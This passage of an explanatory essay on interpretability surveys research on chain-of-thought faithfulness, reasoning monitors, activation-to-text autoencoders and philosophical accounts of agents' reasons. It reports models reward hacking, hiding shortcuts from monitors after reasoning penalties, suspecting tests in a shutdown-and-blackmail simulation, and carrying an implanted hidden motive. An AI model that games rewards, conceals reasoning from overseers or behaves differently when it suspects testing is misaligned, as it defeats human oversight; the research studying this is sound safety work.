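Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network did worse. The best combination of attention heads and other components corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. Patching activations showed that the list of actions mattered much more than the task description, but didn't show which property of the list mattered. The results also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could recover the element from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

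Aghzal and colleagues also tried a more natural counterfactual, deleting the action the agent had chosen from the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. The researchers treat this as a difficulty, because they wanted to compare matched pairs of valid and invented actions. However, the result also shows that an action's presence on the list was a reason for most of the agent's choices. Repeating the deleted action would have counted as an invention, so in most cases the agent must have switched to something else. The experiment could not provide a clean comparison over several steps, because after one different click the two runs were on different pages with different histories.

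### Reasons in the model's own words

Unlike the earlier agents, a language model can be asked why it did something. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may be part of how the model reaches its decision, since every later token depends on it, but it may also leave out the factors that determined the decision.

One can check for an omission by asking the model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was very likely a reason for the choice in the sense used here, and one can look for it in the written reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reports running a test of this kind. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet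 changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four.

That figure is for a 2025 model and for hints that take only one step to use, so the model can follow them without writing them down. When a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the written reasoning should be more informative, and there is evidence that it is. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) discusses experiments by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In one, Gemini models had to solve a difficult science problem while making their written reasoning appear to be about a different subject. They struggled to hide this from a second model that was checking for it.

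A model's written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even if it leaves out some of the model's reasons. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task rather than by doing it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could detect this far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Naru News reports that when the model quit a program's tests early so that the program appeared to pass, monitors caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% with the reasoning.

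This depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and they seem to need to less than before. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result from Emmons and colleagues may still hold for sufficiently hard tasks, but fewer tasks will be hard enough.

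### What happens when training penalises the words

Training can also separate the text from the behaviour directly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's safety work on that model, including a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

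| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved greatly. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number rose by the same 26%. The silent ones would go from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones from 89 to 80. Most hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end, but a monitor that relied on it would miss about four times as many as before.

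A penalty for mentioning shortcuts could lead a model to take them silently, even without any intention to deceive. If an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, an unmentioned shortcut earns 1, and a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5 after the penalty, the model gets more reward by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning than by making an honest attempt.

A comparable run, in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, serves as a rough control. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence about hacking in the first run, although this compares only two runs. Baker and colleagues had warned of the same risk the year before, and Google cites the first run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

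It is less clear what the model computed when it took a shortcut without stating a reason. It may have computed much the same things and left them out of the text, or the shortcut may have become automatic and no longer needed deliberation. The definition of a reason applies in both cases. If a weakness in the grader was the reason for a shortcut, repairing the grader should make the shortcut disappear, whatever the model writes.

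### Turning activations into text

If a model leaves something out of its reasoning, one might still find it in the activations. The difficulty with a linear probe is that the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Their method uses three copies of one model:

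1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save its activations h at one token in a middle or late layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to produce the original activations.
4. Training reduces the squared distance |h − reconstruction(z)|², so the verbaliser earns more reward when its description helps the reconstructor.

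After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions left out a good deal. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers train both copies on summaries of text first, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language.

One of their experiments is a counterfactual test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house"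 about half the time. As in Sokoban, changing a planned later step changed what the model did, though some of the new endings were odd.

The descriptions also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker, so the researchers searched the training data for a cause. They confirmed this lead when they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies that had not been translated.

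*LatentQA* trains a model on pairs of questions and answers about activations, so that users can ask their own questions about them. This training requires examples with known answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out single concepts from intermediate layers. The user must then work out how the concepts are connected.

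### Suspicion that nobody wrote down

The method has been used to study whether models can tell that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns something it could use as blackmail. In some runs where Claude did not use blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, the descriptions of its activations included sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

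In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for conversations with real users. If Claude behaved well because of this suspicion, the tests reveal little about how it would behave without it.

But the verbaliser is also a language model, so, as with the probes, it may be inferring something that the activations don't contain. The activations may represent only an engineer, a threat and a convenient secret, and the verbaliser may be adding the conclusion that the scene looks staged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of suspicion became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This would be expected if Claude was suspicious, but also if the verbaliser was drawing its own conclusions, since a more realistic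 scene would give it less reason for suspicion. A stronger test, like the one used for the rhyme, would be to edit the suspicion out of the description, add the resulting difference to the activations and see whether Claude then turns to blackmail.

A test with a known answer gives some reassurance that the descriptions contain useful information. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained in earlier work to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator given the descriptions, but not the training data that had implanted the motive, identified it in only 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

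Descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. One description of the couplet, for example, mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch an invented detail like this by checking the prompt, but they have no such record for checking a claim about what the model was computing. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it describes, and Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

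Anthropic's researchers have nonetheless moved towards tools of this kind. Lindsey writes that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve, which makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent. Lindsey does not consider tools that turn activations into text reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

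## Does understanding a policy mean predicting it, knowing its goal or knowing its mechanism?

Researchers who agree on every measurement of a network can still disagree about whether anyone understands it. Suppose a description of Claude's activations mentions suspicion. One researcher may be satisfied if assuming that Claude is suspicious predicts what it does next. Another may want evidence that the suspicion caused the action, or an account of how the network computes it. Philosophers have long argued about this question for people and animals, and several groups have turned the philosophers' positions into definitions that one can apply to a trained policy.

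### Predicting a policy from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can understand a system by treating it as if it were rational. We work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from a system's construction and the laws of physics. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his position as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well that description works.

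*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanations by goal and by mechanism, using examples taken partly from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, but physics does. For a thermostat, the mechanism ("heat when it is too cold") and the goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe. But a mechanical description of the network that picks moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be mostly "a large list of apparently arbitrary weights", while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. The AlphaGo example is probably the best argument for the intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent with goals.

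Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. For a recorded path τ, they calculate two weighted averages, called mixtures:

p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of (prior weight of d) × (probability of τ under d)

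p_agt(τ) = sum over goals R of (prior weight of R) × (probability of τ if the system pursues R)

If both kinds of description start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

One test compares how probable a system's path is under a mixture of agents, which pursue goals, and under a mixture of devices, which only react to their inputs. In a small grid with four coloured balloons, a path straight to one balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The test classified running in circles and turning at every wall as device behaviour, although an onlooker might have said in the second case that the system wanted to avoid walls. It still classified a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

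Langosco and colleagues use the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the other. To check the definition, they wrote scripts that produced four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid. In the middle columns below, a lower number means a better fit.

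| Scripted path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes a policy that navigates competently to the wrong place from one that fails to navigate. But these paths did not come from a trained network, and the devices were weak alternatives because each could respond only to its last move and the type of cell in front of it. A device that stored the right move for every square would fit the second path perfectly, and only a low prior weight could count against it.

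Orseau and colleagues discuss how large that penalty can be. If the devices include every computer program, weighted by length, one can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a program that works out the best actions for a goal. This adds a fixed length, so the evidence for agency has a fixed limit, however long one watches. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit. Langosco and colleagues add that useful prior weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

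Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to measuring goals at all. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and it may want to eat the cheese now or store it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour, but someone still has to say which goal to score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, rather than an objective property of the system.

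Dennett's followers can accept that conclusion. A more practical problem is that several goals may predict the observed behaviour equally well but predict different behaviour in other situations, as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the corridor did.

### What choices reveal about an agent's model of the world

Behaviour can reveal more than a likely goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal how its environment works. The proof makes three main assumptions:

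- The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent observes all of it, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent receives a goal as an input and responds with a definite action.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The method offers the agent choices between two incompatible tasks. Suppose a door sometimes opens when pushed. The agent must push it ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most three times, or that it opens more often. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. If we raise the threshold from three until the agent switches, we learn roughly how often the door opens. Repeating this for every action and state gives a model of the whole environment. If P is the true probability of some change,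 the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and at most 0.05 for n = 201. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound for n = 51 rises to about 0.14. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

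They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the third assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is the strongest result for studying policies from the outside, since it requires no access to activations or weights. However, it takes the agent's goal as given, so it cannot be used to discover that goal. It recovers the environment's real rules rather than the agent's representation of them, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The result does not apply to the CoinRun and maze agents, because they have no input for specifying a different goal.

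### When a reason must be a cause

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can fit an action without explaining it. He takes a reason to be a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, combined with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone may donate to a charity that they admire and that their boss runs. Both facts give them a reason to donate, but perhaps they donated only because of their boss. Davidson writes that a person can have a reason and act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks's 2004 lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). He argues that the real reason is the one that caused the action.

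For example, the explanation "it went right to get the coin" fits every rightward step Policy R took in training, although the coin's position never affected what the policy did.

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, doesn't accept the argument, because he thinks several philosophers have explained the "because" without causes. He defends Davidson's conclusion in another way: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. That argument is weaker for trained policies, because training can also explain the match. R's steps agreed with the reward because training had strengthened them, not because R responded to the coin.

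Davidson also saw that causation isn't sufficient. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would achieve it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally. Experiments on networks can go wrong in a similar way. Random edits made the Sokoban agent take the longer route, probably just by disrupting the shorter one.

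Testing for causes requires an account of what a cause is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the view that causes are things one could manipulate to change their effects. In James Woodward's version (2003), X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, which rules out the "fat-hand" changes that Atrey and colleagues warned about. Critics call the account circular because it uses causal ideas to define an intervention. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define causation in non-causal terms. It is less of a problem for an experimenter, who doesn't need to know whether X affects the action to check that an edit to X can't affect it in some other way.

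### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses interventions to define intention. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if, were that outcome guaranteed, another action would be just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow, she wouldn't water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were certain to be destroyed, Bob would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

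The maze with the key and the door shows how the test works. The agent takes the 12-step route via the key. Suppose this route also switches on a lamp and that, if the door were open, walking straight through it would take 10 steps.

| What we guarantee | Best alternative | Its return | At least as good as −12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Winding path | −20 | No |
| The door is open | Straight through the door | −10 | Yes |
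| The lamp is on | Winding path | −20 | No |

The agent therefore intended to open the door but not to switch on the lamp. In general, if π is the agent's policy and π′ an alternative, the condition is

expected return of π ≤ expected return of π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would have made them

Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. This covers cases where someone acts for several reasons at once. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and would not have given if any of these benefits were missing, she intended all three together. The newsletter she receives as a donor isn't part of the minimal set.

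An agent intends, in this sense, only some of the things its behaviour depends on. The walls of the maze are reasons for the agent's route in the sense used so far, because moving them would change the route, but the agent doesn't intend the walls to be there.

The calculation uses the agent's beliefs and goals, which we usually can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which they fix the outcome in the real environment and check whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent adopts an optimal policy after every such change to the environment and switches policies only when it gains from switching. By the behavioural test, the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin.

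Few trained networks meet those conditions. A network that had learned to fetch keys might still fetch one when the door was already open. By the behavioural test, it would then have no intention to open the door, but it may only have failed to detect that the door was open.

The test can also find intentions that probably aren't there. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. By this test, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, and Ward and colleagues discuss both possibilities. The sentence was meant to change one outcome but probably changed something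 else, so it fails Woodward's condition on interventions.

### Knowing the mechanism

A third position is that we understand a policy only when we know how it produces its actions. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and how it is physically built. A cash register, for example, adds prices, does so by adding digits and carrying, and may be built from metal wheels or transistors.

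Suppose two networks both implement a coin-seeking policy in the seven-cell corridor:

| Level | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The step towards the coin | The step towards the coin |
| Procedure | Looks up a stored move for each of the 42 arrangements | Subtracts its own cell number from the coin's and steps right if the result is positive |
| Construction | One set of weights | Another set of weights |

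Moving the coin changes both networks' choices in the same way, so no behavioural test in this corridor can tell them apart. But if someone adds two cells, the second network will probably still find the coin, while the first has no stored move for the new cells. Anyone who knows the procedures can predict this before the corridor changes, which is the best argument for studying mechanisms. The Sokoban researchers did something similar when they traced failures on large boards to fading activations and fixed many of those failures.

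The level of the explanation matters. Du and Chung note that a list of all the weights and computations in a circuit would describe its operation accurately, but researchers would value it much less than an insight into how the circuit implements its function. No one could use the list to predict what the policy will do in a longer corridor without running the network.

A useful account of a mechanism therefore omits most of the details, and the omitted details may determine the action, as they did in the forgotten chess puzzles.

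Rajcic and Søgaard argue that inspecting a network's internals may not reveal its goal, since different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights don't encode goals. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have told them apart, so the weights probably did contain the information. The result does show that a method for finding goals has to do more than compare lists of weights.

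They also describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal depends partly on the environment and need not be completely encoded in the agent. That may be right about the word "goal", but someone who knew that the mouse's brain represented only "yellow" could predict that it would run to a yellow sponge, which someone told only that it wants cheese would not expect.

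### Answering the question someone asked

The criteria so far don't depend on whether anyone hears the explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that explanations answer people's questions, and that these questions are usually contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two relevant causes instead of a complete list.

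The agent in the maze steps towards the key. If someone asks why it didn't walk straight to the door, the answer is that the door is locked. If they ask why it didn't take the winding path, the answer is that the path is eight steps longer. The action and the mechanism are the same in both cases, but neither answer would help with the other question. To give the right answer, we need to know which alternative the person has in mind, and no account of the network includes that.

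Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2017), calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. By this standard, a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to understand than a very small neural network. Large networks fail this test, so researchers often use a weaker one, in which people see an explanation and then predict what the policy will do.

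Being able to predict a policy is a sensible requirement for understanding it, because it replaces a feeling of understanding with something measurable. Anderson and colleagues found that better descriptions of an agent don't necessarily lead to better predictions.

Predicting a policy correctly isn't enough to show that someone understands it. Someone who mistakenly believes that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin will still predict it very well in ordinary levels, so a test of understanding has to include situations where a mistaken explanation gives the wrong prediction. The kind of explanation needed also depends on the audience, since an engineer may be able to use a description of a mechanism that would be no use to a passenger in a self-driving car.

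### Do trained policies have reasons at all?

Some people would reject the question "what was its reason?" for any trained network. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a similar caution about animals from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argue that approaching food does not by itself show that an animal has an intention, and that one can test for intentions only under strict laboratory conditions.

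The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a middle position in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs, are not. Both learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs help bring about (their instrumental value).

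One difficulty with defining agents by their training history is that a supervised network could learn to imitate an agent perfectly, and might even end up with the same weights. It would be odd if only one of them were an agent. A defender of the definition could reply that history matters in other cases too. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping it helped earlier animals survive, and an exact copy assembled by chance would arguably have no function. This seems a reasonable view of functions, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the copy will do.

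A system can be an agent in this minimal sense without acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, suggests that systems may reasonably count as acting for reasons if they use a model of the environment to search forward through possible actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar condition for agency itself, the ability to make counterfactual models of what one's actions would cause.

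On Butlin's view, a policy that looks up a stored move does not act for reasons, but Leela's full engine, which searches through continuations, may well do so. Leela's network without the search and the Sokoban network are harder to classify, because researchers disagree about how much of what they do is search. The proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle these cases, because a policy can encode a model of its world without searching through it.

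Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and is guided by. Given the reward, the coin was a normative reason for going right, even though it didn't influence policy R. Counterfactual tests show what a choice depends on, which is a reason only in the sense that ice can be the reason a bridge is closed, although the bridge has no reasons of its own. They don't directly reveal normative or motivating reasons.

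Someone who doubts that networks have motives can therefore still accept that the buzzsaw feature was a reason for the CoinRun agent's jumps. But they should be less confident that a policy will look for another way to the same outcome when its usual route is blocked, because it may only be responding to a feature rather than searching for ways to reach that outcome. We can find out only by blocking the route.
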